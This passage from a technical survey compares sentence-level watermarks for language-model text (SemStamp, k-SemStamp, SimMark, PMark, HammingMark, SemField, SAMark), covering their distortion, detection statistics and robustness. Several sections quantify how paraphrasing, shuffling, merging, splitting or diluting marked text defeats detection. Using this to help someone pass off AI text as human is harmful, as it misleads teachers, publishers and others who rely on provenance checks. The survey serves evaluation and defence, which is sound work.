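A sentence belongs to the cluster with the nearest of the eight centres. As in SemStamp, the previous sentence's cluster number seeds a random draw that makes two of the eight clusters valid, and the program resamples until a sentence falls in one of them. The margin now requires the nearest centre to be closer than any other by at least 0.035 in cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). This rule rejected 42.0% of candidates, about half the share that SemStamp's margin rejected, because most sentences now lie well inside a cluster.

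On news text paraphrased by GPT-3.5, k-SemStamp also detected more of the watermarked passages than SemStamp, 55.5% against 33.9% at a 1% false positive rate. On book summaries, k-SemStamp's text had a perplexity of 11.82, compared with 11.89 for unmarked text, 14.92 for the green list and 20.34 for SIR.

However, the clusters tie the mark to a subject domain. If their centres are learned from news, nearly all the sentences in a novel or a legal contract may fall into one or two clusters. Sun and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every plausible next sentence falls into the same region. If that region is valid, the program accepts any candidate, and the sentence provides no evidence because unmarked text would also have passed. If the region is not valid, the program rejects every candidate until it runs out of attempts and keeps an unmarked sentence. SemStamp's regions can have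 the same problem.

Hou and colleagues also train a separate encoder for each domain. To test how much this matters, they marked book summaries with an encoder trained on news.

| Rewriter | Encoder trained on book summaries | Encoder trained on news |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Pegasus, low overlap | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Parrot | 86.3% | 65.5% |
| Parrot, low overlap | 88.9% | 61.9% |

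They call the drop minor, but at a 1% false positive rate it is 16 to 27 percentage points. After Parrot, the version with the news encoder did worse than SIR, which scored 72.9% and 76.5%. A company that sells a news-writing tool could accept this restriction. A general chatbot would need a set of clusters for every kind of writing, and its detector would have to identify the right set for each text.

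### Comparing each sentence with its neighbour

*SimMark* (Dabiriaghdam and Wang, 2025) uses a similarity range instead of regions. The cosine similarity between each sentence and the one before it must fall between 0.68 and 0.76, and the program resamples up to 100 times until a candidate meets this condition. About 19% of the unmarked model's sentences already fall in that range.

A narrow range, or one far from the usual similarities, makes suitable sentences hard to find, while a wide range in the middle would include most human writing and cause false alarms. Dabiriaghdam and Wang therefore recommend a range towards one end of the distribution of similarities.

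They use Instructor-Large, a general-purpose encoder, without further training. Along with each sentence, it takes an instruction, such as a request to represent the sentence for measuring cosine similarity. Changing the instruction changes the embeddings, so the instruction can serve as part of the secret, and the owner can change it often.

A paraphrase can push a similarity slightly outside the range, so the detector gives partial credit. A pair inside the range counts as 1, and a pair outside it counts as

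c = exp(−250 × distance to the nearest end of the range)

A sentence pair with a similarity of 0.762, which is 0.002 above the accepted range, still counts as 0.61 of a match, but a pair at 0.77 counts as only 0.08. This soft counting raised detection of watermarked news text after Pegasus paraphrasing from 88.7% to 90.3% at a 1% false positive rate, so most of SimMark's robustness comes from other parts of the method.

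The detector compares the total with the number expected in human writing and computes a z-score. In one published example, unmarked text scored 0.14, marked text 9.48, and a GPT-3.5 paraphrase of the marked text 6.94. The threshold was 5.03, although a bell curve would give 2.33 for a 1% false positive rate and 1.64 for 5%. Sentence pairs in a human text are probably not independent, since a closely focused article may have many pairs with similarity scores in the same narrow range. Dabiriaghdam and Wang set the threshold using human-written text instead of relying on the bell curve.

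The next table gives TPR@1% on news for the three sentence-level schemes.

| Rewriter | SemStamp | k-SemStamp | SimMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| Pegasus | 83.7% | 92.7% | 90.3% |
| Parrot | 56.2% | 78.7% | 88.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.9% | 55.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-3.5, low overlap | 31.3% | 50.2% | 38.8% |

SimMark does especially well against Parrot. Its encoder was not trained on paraphrases from any of these programs, while the encoders of the other two schemes were trained on paraphrases from Pegasus. But Dabiriaghdam and Wang copied the other schemes' figures from earlier papers and could not fully reproduce them with the published code. Their own results for k-SemStamp on book summaries were so different that they left them out of one comparison. Sun and colleagues later retested SimMark on larger models and measured much lower detection rates.

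Sun and colleagues also criticise the rule itself. Paraphrasing both sentences of a pair can push their similarity outside a range only 0.08 wide, even if each keeps its meaning. The similarity between neighbouring sentences also varies in ordinary writing, and a contrast, an elaboration or a change of subject may need a value that the rule forbids.

A second version of SimMark measures the straight-line distance between embeddings instead of their cosine similarity. On book summaries, its text had a perplexity of 9.67, lower than the 11.89 of unmarked text. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the lower perplexity is not a sign of better writing. In the published sample for this version, the characters discuss the people they know in London, find that everyone there knows someone they know, and then decide to make friends with anyone they meet.

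### What the design cannot handle

In all these tests, the paraphraser reworded one sentence at a time, though GPT-3.5 also saw the earlier text as context. The number and order of the sentences therefore stayed the same, so the tests did not expose the design's main weakness, which is that each sentence's evidence depends on the sentence before it.

Shuffling the 12 sentences of the worked example without changing a word gives almost all of them a new predecessor. About one time in eight, the new predecessor has the same signature as the old one, so the sentence stays valid. Otherwise, it is valid only by chance. On average, about 4.1 sentences remain valid and z falls from 6 to about 0.8. Even swapping two neighbouring sentences gives a new predecessor to both of them and to the sentence after them.

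Merging two sentences produces a new sentence with its own embedding, so the new sentence and the one after it are valid only by chance. In the example, one merger lowers z from 6 to about 4.7. If an editor merges all 12 sentences in pairs, the six new ones contain no usable evidence. Splitting sentences does similar damage. According to *AliMark* (2026), advanced paraphrasers commonly merge and split sentences.

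Even stray punctuation can interfere with detection, because a sentence splitter may treat an isolated exclamation mark as a sentence. Gumma and colleagues include such insertions in their stress tests, along with deleting, reordering and diluting sentences. Six stray marks among the 12 sentences would lower z to about 2.4, although a detector could avoid this by skipping fragments without words.

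Removing the link between neighbouring sentences solves part of the problem. *AliMark* matches the text against a secret sequence of bits, so splitting or merging sentences only shifts the alignment. In *SAMARK*, Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) note that schemes that choose the valid regions from a sentence's position in the text also fail when someone changes the order. Their scheme keeps the same valid region throughout a response, so the order doesn't matter. However, steering every sentence towards one region encourages repetition, so they added filters to remove candidates too similar to earlier sentences.

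Short texts are hard to detect even when they haven't been edited. If a quarter of the regions are valid and all S sentences fall in them, the z-score is √(3S). The chance that three human-written sentences are all valid is 1 in 64, or 1.6%, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate needs at least four sentences to flag a text. At the survival rate in the worked example, the average paraphrased text needs about 14 sentences to reach a z-score of 2.33, which is more than many emails and chatbot answers contain.

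A long text can hide the mark as well. Suppose a student pastes the 12 marked sentences, unchanged, into an essay. The expected z-score falls as the total number of sentences N grows:

z = 9 / √(0.1875 N)

With the marked passage unaltered, z is 3 in a 48-sentence essay and about 2.3, the 1% threshold, in an 80-sentence essay. If the student paraphrases the 12 marked sentences first, z is only about 1.5 even in a 24-sentence essay.

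## Can a sentence watermark avoid changing what the model says?

A sentence watermark discards sentences that the model would otherwise have written, which makes some continuations impossible at that point in the text and others more likely.

A scheme is distortion-free if it leaves the model's output distribution unchanged when averaged over all secret keys. Each key must still make some sentences more likely, or nobody could detect the watermark, but these shifts differ between keys and cancel out in the average.

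### Why random regions do not cancel out

Suppose that after a sentence about a budget vote, a model quotes a supporter 90% of the time and an opponent 10% of the time. The two kinds of sentence lie in separate regions, and the key makes only one region valid.

| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked model | 90% | 10% |
| Key makes the supporters' region valid | 100% | 0% |
| Key makes the opponents' region valid | 0% | 100% |
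| Average over keys | 50% | 50% |

Each region is valid equally often, which looks fair. But a quotation from an opponent is now five times as likely as before.

Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMARK*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, worked out the general case for SemStamp without its margin. If the model writes sentence s with probability P(s), and s lies in region u, its probability averaged over keys becomes

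P′(s) = P(s) × (1/C) Σ 1/q(S)

The sum runs over every valid set S that contains u. C is the number of possible sets, and q(S) is the share of the model's natural output that falls in S. SemStamp makes two of eight regions valid, so C is 28. If each region holds an eighth of the output, q(S) is always 1/4. Seven of the 28 sets contain u, so the factor after P(s) is 1.

Huo and colleagues proved that this is the only distortion-free case. When two sets are identical except for one region, the set with the more common region has the larger q(S) and adds less to the sum. The more common region therefore always gets the smaller factor, and the watermark moves probability from common meanings to rare ones. If one region holds 65% of the natural output and the other seven hold 5% each, the common region's share falls to about 23%.

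SemStamp's hyperplanes are random, so its regions aren't guaranteed to be equal. The proof also assumes a fresh random draw for every sentence, but SemStamp derives the draw from the previous sentence's signature, and neighbouring sentences tend to share a subject. k-SemStamp has the same problem. SimMark uses a fixed range, with no random draw to balance out its bias.

### Cutting at the median

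PMark, the scheme that Huo and colleagues propose, draws the boundary after seeing the candidates. It uses several secret vectors, called channels, each at right angles to the others, and a secret bit for each channel at each sentence position:

1. Have the model write 64 candidates for the next sentence.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each candidate's embedding and the first secret vector.
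3. Split the candidates at the median similarity, which gives two groups of 32. Keep the upper group if the secret bit is 1 and the lower group if it is 0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the survivors with the next vector. Four vectors reduce 64 candidates to 32, 16, 8 and then 4.
5. Pick one of the remaining candidates at random.

Here is a small version with four candidates, two vectors and invented similarities. The secret bits are 1 and then 0.

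| Candidate | First vector | After the first cut | Second vector | After the second cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor called the vote a mistake. | 0.05 | Kept | −0.01 | Kept |
| Parents had protested for weeks. | −0.02 | Dropped | | |
| The money will pay for two new schools. | 0.03 | Kept | 0.02 | Dropped |
| Work on the first begins in May. | −0.04 | Dropped | | |

The proof that one channel is distortion-free is short. Fix the N candidates. Each belongs to exactly one half, and the secret bit selects that half with probability 1/2. The program then picks each of the N/2 sentences in it with probability 2/N, so any given candidate wins with probability

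1/2 × 2/N = 1/N

That is the same as picking one of the N candidates at random. Every candidate came from the unmarked model, so a random pick has the unmarked model's distribution. Adding channels doesn't change this. With four, a candidate survives the cuts with probability 1/16 and is then chosen with probability 1/4, which again gives 1/64.

In the budget example, about six of the 64 candidates quote an opponent. If the secret vector ranks those six highest, the upper half contains six opponents and 26 supporters, and the lower half contains 32 supporters. Averaged over the secret bit, an opponent appears 9.4% of the time, the same as the opponents' share of the candidates. SemStamp's boundary would have raised that rate to 50%.

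The detector has a harder job, because the medians are not in the text. It has to give the model the same preceding text, generate new candidates for every sentence and estimate the medians again, which is expensive. It then checks each sentence against each vector. With b vectors and T sentences, G of the bT checks succeed, and

z = (G − bT/2) / √(bT/4)

Twelve sentences and four vectors give 48 checks, so a perfect score has a z of 6.9, compared with 3.5 for one vector. If editing makes a fifth of the checks fail, the average z falls to about 4.2 with four vectors and 2.1 with one. A 1% false positive rate requires a z of 2.33, so the scheme needs the extra vectors to be usable after edits. The detector's new medians differ slightly from the originals, so it also gives partial credit for near misses, as SimMark does.

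Huo and colleagues also give a robustness guarantee, but it is too loose to help with real paraphrases. If d is one minus the cosine similarity between a sentence and its rewrite, rewriting changes the sentence's similarity to a secret vector by at most √(2d). When the rewrite has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original, that limit is 0.45. Nearly all sentences have similarities to the secret vector within 0.08 of zero, so the bound allows any of them to cross the median. It rules out some crossings only when the rewrite's cosine similarity to the original exceeds about 0.997.

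### What the guarantee leaves out

PMark's guarantee holds only for a single answer to a question. The secret bits depend only on the sentence's position, so they are the same each time a user repeats the question. In the example with one vector, the repeated answers would quote opponents about 19% of the time under one bit and never under the other. The average over keys matches the natural rate of 10%, but neither bit does on its own. Token-level schemes such as SynthID-Text avoid this by leaving out the watermark when a context recurs. Huo and colleagues describe the sentence-level equivalent as an open problem.

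Detection also depends on information that a copied text seldom includes. Sun and colleagues point out that the medians depend on the user's prompt and on the model's version and settings. If someone quotes an answer without its first two sentences, the detector also compares each remaining sentence with the wrong secret bits.

The offline version of PMark removes most of these requirements by assuming that every median is zero. Most embeddings are nearly perpendicular to a random vector, so the assumption is reasonable on average. The program generates candidate sentences and keeps one that is on the required side of zero for as many vectors as possible. The detector needs the encoder, the vectors and the secret bits, but not the language model or the prompt.

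This gives up the exact guarantee. Let p be the share of natural next sentences that lie above zero on a single vector. The secret bit gives each side half of the output, so the largest change in the probability of any kind of sentence is

|p − 1/2|

The change is five percentage points if p is 0.55 but 40 points if p is 0.9, which brings back the full problem from the budget example. The average over all text is a poor guide to any one case, because the possible next sentences in an article share a subject and their embeddings may lie mostly on one side. Huo and colleagues give no explicit bound for several vectors and rely on perplexity being close to that of unmarked text.

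### Following the thread of the text

HammingMark, which Sun and colleagues proposed in September 2026, makes no attempt to be distortion-free. It tries to place the accepted region where the model's next sentence was likely to land anyway:

1. Use eight secret hyperplanes to turn the previous sentence's embedding into an 8-bit code, as SemStamp does with three.
2. Have the model write a candidate and compute its code.
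3. Keep the candidate if at least six of its eight bits match the previous sentence's code. Otherwise try again, and after 16 failures keep the last one.

If the previous code is 10110010, a candidate with the code 10100011 passes because it differs in two places, while one with the code 00100111 fails because it differs in four.

Neighbouring sentences usually overlap in meaning, so their codes tend to agree. As in SemStamp, each bit differs with probability θ/π. This gives the following chances of acceptance, averaged over random hyperplanes.

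| Cosine similarity to the previous sentence | Chance that at least 6 of 8 bits match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.7 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 91% |

The table also shows the distortion, since a sentence that changes the subject is much less likely to pass than one that continues it. This holds whichever hyperplanes the key selects, so averaging over keys does not remove the preference. SemStamp favours rare meanings, while HammingMark favours meanings closer to the current one. The short code still allows variety, since even an unrelated sentence passes about one time in seven.

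Sun and colleagues measured how well each rule fits a model by its natural acceptance, the share of the unmarked model's sentences that already satisfy the rule. They generated 300 next sentences for each of 100 prompts. The acceptance rate was 58% for HammingMark, 34% for SimMark, 13% for k-SemStamp and 4% for SemStamp. Much of SemStamp's low rate comes from its margin.

Sun and colleagues ran a control experiment to isolate the effect of following the previous sentence. Of the 256 possible codes, 37 differ from a given code in at most two places. The researchers replaced those 37 with 37 codes chosen at random and changed nothing else. Natural acceptance fell from 0.58 to 0.15, close to the 0.14 (37/256) that random selection predicts for any model. The number of accepted codes was the same in both cases, so the gain comes from accepting codes close to the previous sentence's code.

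The same paper compares perplexity on web text (C4) and book summaries (BookSum), with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as generators. PMark is the offline version.

| Scheme | Mistral, C4 | Mistral, BookSum | Qwen, C4 | Qwen, BookSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 4.51 | 6.20 | 5.52 | 4.45 |
| HammingMark | 4.61 | 6.40 | 5.38 | 4.75 |
| PMark | 5.13 | 8.26 | 6.32 | 6.39 |
| SimMark | 8.34 | 14.25 | 8.11 | 10.28 |
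| SemStamp | 9.36 | 14.98 | 9.46 | 11.49 |
| k-SemStamp | 10.78 | 15.72 | 11.67 | 10.30 |

HammingMark's perplexity stays within 0.30 of unmarked text in every test, while SemStamp roughly doubles perplexity. Hou and colleagues found almost no change when they tested SemStamp on a small model. The newer models have had instruction training, which may concentrate their probability on fewer continuations, as in the budget example. A badly placed region would then do more harm.

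HammingMark also stayed close to the unmarked model on tasks that leave less freedom. Sun and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequence an answer shares with a reference answer. On long-form question answering, HammingMark scored 0.33, the unmarked model 0.34, and PMark 0.29. On news summaries, HammingMark and the unmarked model both scored 0.36, and PMark scored 0.32.

Sun and colleagues also tested variety by generating 300 next sentences for each prompt under each watermark and measuring how far apart their embeddings were. HammingMark kept 95% of the unmarked model's variety, SimMark 79%, PMark 71%, k-SemStamp 56% and SemStamp 50%. PMark's guarantee doesn't cover this case, where the same prompt is repeated. The researchers say that no watermark in the test uses the encoder they measured with, but it is PMark's default, which may exaggerate PMark's loss.

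### Could ordinary writing pass the test?

If 58% of unmarked sentences satisfy HammingMark's rule, each passing sentence is weak evidence of a watermark. A 200-token text contains about ten pairs of neighbouring sentences. All ten would pass by chance in 0.4% of unmarked texts, and at least nine would pass in 3.6%. A detector with a 1% false positive rate could therefore flag only texts in which all ten pass. For about 1.3% of sentences on C4, the program runs out of attempts and keeps a failing sentence, so the detector would miss roughly one marked text in eight.

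The detector still caught 99% of marked C4 texts, so the unmarked texts that set its threshold must pass less often than 58%. This fits another of the paper's figures, that natural sentence pairs match in 4.8 of their eight bits on average, or 60%. An accepted pair matches in at least six, or 75%. A second detector averages the bit matches across a whole text, about 80 bits, which is usually enough to tell 60% from 75%. Its threshold for a 1% false positive rate was within 5% of 0.75 in every collection.

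Continuity alone does not explain the detection rate. When Sun and colleagues scored marked texts with the wrong hyperplanes, detection fell from 99% to 8%. They also built a version without a secret hash, which accepted any sentence whose cosine similarity to the previous one exceeded 0.63. This version had the same natural acceptance rate, 58%, but its detector caught only 68% of unedited marked texts.

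The remaining 8% is eight times the nominal false positive rate. Sun and colleagues correctly say that it isn't a false positive rate, because those texts were watermarked. But the wrong hyperplanes weren't used to generate them, so their unusual continuity presumably raised the scores. A human text with the same continuity should trigger the detector about as often.

Human writing whose neighbouring sentences are more similar would be falsely flagged more often. Bits match 75% of the time when the angle between neighbouring sentences is 45 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.71. If every pair in a human text were that similar, its score would on average be at the threshold, and the detector could flag around half of such texts. The average of 4.8 matching bits corresponds to a similarity of about 0.31, well below that level.

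Yet some ordinary text is much more continuous than that. The cosine rule accepted 58% of the unmarked model's next sentences, meaning that their similarity to the sentence before was above 0.63. Sun and colleagues do not reconcile this with the average of 4.8 bits, and they did not test human writing chosen for strong continuity, such as contracts, instructions or encyclopedia entries on a narrow subject. They set each threshold using 500 unmarked texts from the same collection as the test texts, and recommend checking the 0.75 default before using it on other kinds of text.

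A stricter rule strengthens the evidence but makes the text less fluent. Requiring seven matching bits raised perplexity on C4 from 4.61 to 5.33. Requiring five left it at 4.61, but the detector caught only 71% of unedited marked texts.

### One direction for the whole document

SemField, which Gumma and colleagues published in October 2026, does without regions and comparisons between neighbours. The key generates one secret vector ω (omega), whose entries come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The program keeps a running sum A of the embeddings of the sentences so far, each scaled to length 1. For every new sentence, it generates 64 candidates, adds each in turn to the sum and computes

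Z = (ω · A) / ‖A‖

It keeps the candidate with the highest Z. The detector adds up the embeddings in the finished text and computes Z from the sum. The order of addition doesn't matter, so shuffling intact sentences doesn't change Z.

Dividing by the length of A prevents repetition from counting as new evidence. If a text repeats one sentence 12 times, the sum is 12 times as long but points the same way, and the score is that of a single sentence. More generally, suppose each of T sentences has a score of f on its own and any two have a cosine similarity of ρ (rho). Then

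Z = Tf / √(T + T(T − 1)ρ)

With an f of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.2, SemField's score is 2.4 after four sentences and 2.9 after 12, and it can never exceed 3.4. In a text on a narrower subject, with a ρ of 0.5, the limit is 2.1. SemStamp's z-score keeps growing as the text gets longer, whereas SemField's levels off, and does so sooner when the sentences are more alike.

If a text was written without the key, Z follows a standard normal distribution, because it is a fixed weighted sum of the normally distributed entries of ω. A threshold of 2.33 should therefore give a 1% false positive rate. But that rate is an average over keys. Under the same key, two documents' scores are as strongly correlated as their summed embeddings are similar, so if the secret vector points towards football, articles about football will tend to score high. In the tests, a 1% rate required a threshold of about 2.56, so Gumma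 and colleagues also set thresholds using 10,000 unmarked texts. In a test with 100 keys and 500 marked texts per key, the detector flagged on average 99.5% of texts when given the right key and 1.07% when given another key.

A second version allows the text to lean either towards ω or directly away from it. The program sets the direction with the first sentence, choosing the candidate with the largest score in either direction, and the detector ignores the sign of the score. This gives the program more choice at the start but requires a higher threshold, about 2.8 in the tests.

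SemField isn't distortion-free. Among 64 candidates for the sentence after the budget vote, at least one will almost certainly quote an opponent. If the secret vector separates the two kinds of sentence, opponents rank highest under half the keys, and with those keys the program picks one every time. Averaged over all keys, it quotes an opponent 50% of the time, as SemStamp does. Choosing the extreme candidate also favours unusual sentences over typical ones, especially when the candidates vary more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, from 0.7 to 1.0 increased average detection across clean and rewritten text from 88.2% to 97.4%. It also raised perplexity from 6.9 to 34.7, although some of that increase would occur without a watermark.

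At the lower temperature, SemField's perplexity was between 6.3 and 8.8 on three small models, close to the median of 12 other schemes and below the 9.7 of human text. Gumma and colleagues also used MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text and gives 1 for a perfect match. The two versions of SemField scored from 0.58 to 0.82, PMark from 0.37 to 0.48 and SemStamp from 0.15 to 0.33.

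It is unclear what this large lead measures. SynthID-Text scored between 0.01 and 0.02 on the same test, although a chat model judged its text as good as unmarked text in the comparison by Schäfer and colleagues. All the token-level schemes scored almost zero, which suggests that MAUVE reflects some difference between writing token by token and choosing among whole sentences. A score for unmarked text would have settled the question, but Gumma and colleagues don't give one. PMark also had the lowest perplexity of all the schemes, from 3.9 to 4.3, but Sun and colleagues found its offline version less fluent than unmarked text in all four of their settings.

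### One region for the whole response

SAMark, from May 2026, uses PMark's secret vectors to define its single valid region. Every sentence in a response must have the same pattern of positive and negative similarities to those vectors. Huo and colleagues use two vectors in the SAMark paper, so there are four possible patterns, and one is drawn at random for each response. If the pattern is plus and minus, every sentence must have a positive similarity to the first vector and a negative one to the second.

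Among the candidates that meet this condition, the program favours those far from the boundary. To score a candidate, it multiplies each similarity by its required sign and by 30, applies tanh and adds the results. A similarity of 0.01 in the right direction adds 0.29 to the score, 0.05 adds 0.91 and 0.10 adds nearly 1. The program then draws a sentence at random, with higher-scoring sentences more likely to be chosen.

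The detector has to infer the sign pattern from the text. For each vector, it adds up the similarities of all the sentences and takes the sign of the total. It then scores every sentence against the inferred pattern and compares the average with the variation between scores. The detector also chooses the best-fitting signs for an unmarked text, and a text on one subject may lean consistently to one side of a vector without any watermark. That may be why SAMark caught only 80% to 90% of unedited marked texts when Gumma and colleagues tested it.

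To limit repetition, SAMark rejects a candidate if at least 40% of its four-word sequences have already appeared, or if its cosine similarity to any earlier sentence is 0.8 or more. It also gives a bonus for new words and for distance from earlier sentences. Huo and colleagues measured the effect on book summaries with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and had GPT-4.1-mini compare each marked text with an unmarked one.

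| | With the repetition controls | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated sentences | 0.27% | 7.65% |
| Repeated four-word sequences | 4.96% | 29.11% |
| Judge preferred the marked text | 47.9% | 33.0% |
| Judge preferred the unmarked text | 45.2% | 59.0% |

With the controls, this judge rates the text about as good as unmarked text. But the controls also change which sentences the model can write, and Huo and colleagues acknowledge that SAMark has no distortion-free guarantee.

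Their other judgements are harder to interpret. On C4, the judge preferred SAMark's text to unmarked text in 82% of pairs and the unmarked text in 5%. But when the same judge ranked the output of all the schemes together, the unmarked text did better, with an average position of 5.69 against SAMark's 6.10 (lower is better). With the second generator, a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model, SAMark ranked below unmarked text on both collections.

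## How well do these watermarks survive strong rewriting?

Papers that introduce a watermark usually show it beating its predecessors, but each uses its own language models, rewriters and thresholds, so their figures can't be compared directly. Four papers from 2026 rerun a range of older schemes under shared conditions. Each also presents its team's own scheme, which survived paraphrasing best in three of the four.

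### A chat model against a paraphraser

Sun and colleagues, who designed HammingMark, had Mistral-7B continue 500 passages of web text (C4) for about 200 tokens under each watermark. They then rewrote the outputs with several programs, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large commercial chat model. The table gives TPR@1%.

| Scheme | No rewriting | Pegasus | DIPPER | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
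| Green list | 100% | 51% | 43% | 31% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 23% | 35% | 24% |
| SIR | 98% | 56% | 44% | 38% |
| SemStamp | 82% | 79% | 76% | 32% |
| k-SemStamp | 83% | 46% | 66% | 31% |
| SimMark | 71% | 35% | 23% | 25% |
| PMark (offline version) | 99% | 89% | 75% | 91% |
| HammingMark | 98% | 91% | 93% | 94% |

SemStamp is far ahead of the green list after DIPPER, but the two are level after DeepSeek. SemStamp also dropped sharply on book summaries, from 82% after DIPPER to 20% after DeepSeek, and on web text from Qwen2.5-7B, from 74% to 24%. It relies on neighbouring sentences staying next to each other and keeping their embeddings. A chat model that rewrites a whole passage can merge, split and move sentences, and DeepSeek probably did this more than DIPPER.

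PMark and HammingMark survive rewriting much better. Both collect several pieces of evidence from each sentence, so a small shift in a sentence's embedding removes only some of them. After DeepSeek rewrote the texts, HammingMark's other detector, which records only whether each pair of neighbours passes or fails, caught 90% of them instead of 94%.

HammingMark's robustness depends on its settings, though. When the rule required five matching bits out of eight instead of six, the detector caught only 27% of texts after DIPPER. With seven it caught 98%, but the text was less fluent, as described earlier. Longer codes were more fragile. When Sun and colleagues kept the requirement at three-quarters of the bits, detection after DIPPER fell to 73% with 16 bits and 64% with 32. A longer code measures the similarity between neighbouring sentences more exactly, which leaves less room for the small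 shifts that paraphrasing causes. Sun and colleagues report no test with deleted or shuffled sentences, which is an important gap because the scheme compares each sentence with the one before it.

### Why the studies disagree

All four teams tested rewriting by a chat model on continuations of C4 text. This table sets their TPR@1% figures side by side.

| | Sun and colleagues | Huo and colleagues | Gumma and colleagues | Schäfer and colleagues |
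|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Mistral, 7B | Mistral, 24B | Qwen3, 1.7B | Llama-3.2, 3B |
| Rewriter | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen, 27B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Green list | 31% | 29.0% | 10.6% | 19.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 24% | 25.1% | 11.2% | 42.3% |
| SIR | 38% | – | 26.8% | 63.1% |
| SemStamp | 32% | 17.2% | 8.8% | – |
| k-SemStamp | 31% | 15.5% | 3.6% | 24.1% |
| PMark | 91% | 48.9% | 22.6% | – |
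| SAMark | – | 76.8% | 60.2% | – |
| HammingMark | 94% | – | – | – |
| SemField | – | – | 71.4% | – |

PMark goes from 91% to 23%, and SIR from 63% to 27%. Gaps this large have more than one cause, and the papers contain enough detail to identify several.

How well token-level marks survive depends heavily on what the rewriter is asked to do. In the SAMark paper, Huo and colleagues found that the green list's detector caught 77.7% of texts after a simple request for a rewrite, but 29.0% when they also asked GPT-4.1-mini to avoid the original words and phrases. SAMark's detection rate barely changed, from 78.6% to 76.8%, and PMark's rose from 40.0% to 48.9%. The table uses the stricter request. Gumma and colleagues made a similar request, while Schäfer and colleagues asked only for a paraphrase that kept the meaning and tone, which probably helped SynthID-Text and SIR.

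Survival also depends on the model that generated the text. Sun and colleagues ran the green-list watermark on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with the same code, then had DeepSeek rewrite the texts. The detector caught at least 99% of each model's texts before rewriting, but only 31% of Mistral's and 2% of Qwen's afterward. Qwen's next-word probabilities may be more concentrated, which would let the green bonus change fewer words and leave a weaker watermark from the start.

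The encoder is a likely reason that results for sentence-level schemes differ between studies. SemStamp and k-SemStamp use encoders with extra training on paraphrases, whereas Gumma and colleagues gave the semantic schemes one general-purpose encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2. Without the extra training, paraphrasing a sentence moves its embedding further. In Gumma and colleagues' run on Qwen3-1.7B, the k-SemStamp detector caught 12.8% of texts after DIPPER paraphrasing, against 66% in Sun and colleagues' run. Schäfer and colleagues did use the paraphrase-trained encoder, but with a safety margin of 0.01 instead of the original paper's 0.035.

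Detection also depends on DIPPER's settings. At one moderate rewording setting, Schäfer and colleagues found that k-SemStamp's TPR@1% fell from 40.6% without reordering to 22.0% with maximum reordering, while SIR's fell from 87.4% to 77.4%. These drops are what one would expect, but in SIR's original tests, reordering seemed to help detection.

### Few sentences and coarse thresholds

Ordinary models write longer sentences than the specially trained generator in SemStamp's original tests. Huo and colleagues found that sentences were 20 to 25 tokens long under most token-level schemes, so a 200-token text has only eight to ten sentences.

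With so few units, a small change in the threshold makes a large difference. Suppose a text has nine sentences to count, a quarter of the regions are valid, and each rewritten sentence has a 52% chance of still being valid, as in the worked example for SemStamp. If the sentences are independent, the binomial formula gives these rates.

| Valid sentences needed, out of 9 | Unmarked texts flagged | Rewritten marked texts flagged |
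|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 29% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 11% |

Raising the detection threshold by one sentence cuts the catch rate by more than half, and lowering it by one sentence nearly doubles the catch rate. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on 500 unmarked texts depends on the five highest-scoring ones, so it can easily be one sentence too high or too low.

Gumma and colleagues ran their comparison twice to measure how much the choice of threshold matters. In the first run, they set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using the test texts themselves. In the second, they set it beforehand using 10,000 other human-written documents. SAMark's detection rate after chat rewriting fell from 60.2% in the first run to 47.0% in the second on Qwen3-1.7B, and from 67.2% to 46.6% on OPT-1.3B. The rate for the two-sided version of SemField, which can steer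 text towards or away from its secret vector, rose slightly, from 76.0% to 78.0% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 69.2% to 71.8% on OPT-1.3B. The second run is closer to real use, since a company would have to choose its threshold before seeing the text.

Both SemField versions kept a clear lead in that run, but the margin over the detection threshold is thin for any one text. On OPT-1.3B, the two-sided version's average score fell from 4.6 to 3.2 when the chat model rewrote the text, against a threshold of about 2.8.

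### Missing words and foreign sentences

Crude edits can hurt a sentence-level mark more than a fluent paraphrase does. When Schäfer and colleagues deleted 10% of words at random, k-SemStamp's TPR@1% fell to 47.0%. At 30%, it fell to 9.0%, while SIR's was 94.0%. Deleting words changes the sentence embedding that k-SemStamp relies on, but leaves most of SIR's marked tokens in place. Few people would publish text in that state, so these results are more relevant to typing errors and bad scans than to deliberate rewriting.

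Chat models also delete and add material when they rewrite text. Gumma and colleagues tested these changes separately, without any rewording, on three small models. They compared SemField with SAMark and SwordStamp, a 2026 scheme that marks units smaller than a sentence.

| Change to the text | SemField, two-sided | SAMark | SwordStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 80% of the sentences | 79–84% | 21–23% | 15–28% |
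| Insert stray punctuation marks at 80% of sentence positions | 70–75% | 0% | 92–99% |
| Add unmarked sentences until they make up 80% of the text | 21–29% | 0.2% | 24–28% |

SemField survives deletion because its score levels off as a text grows, so the few sentences that remain score nearly as high as the full text. SwordStamp's evidence adds up over many small units, and deletion removes most of them. SemField's one-sided version did better with added sentences, at 37% to 53%.

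SimMark's detection rate rose as unmarked sentences were added to watermarked text, reaching nearly 100% at the highest level of insertion. When Gumma and colleagues added the same kind of sentences to unmarked documents, the average SimMark score also rose, from 0.22 to 12.39. The new pairs of neighbouring sentences raised the score whether or not the text had a watermark, so the apparent robustness came from false alarms.

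### When the content is fixed

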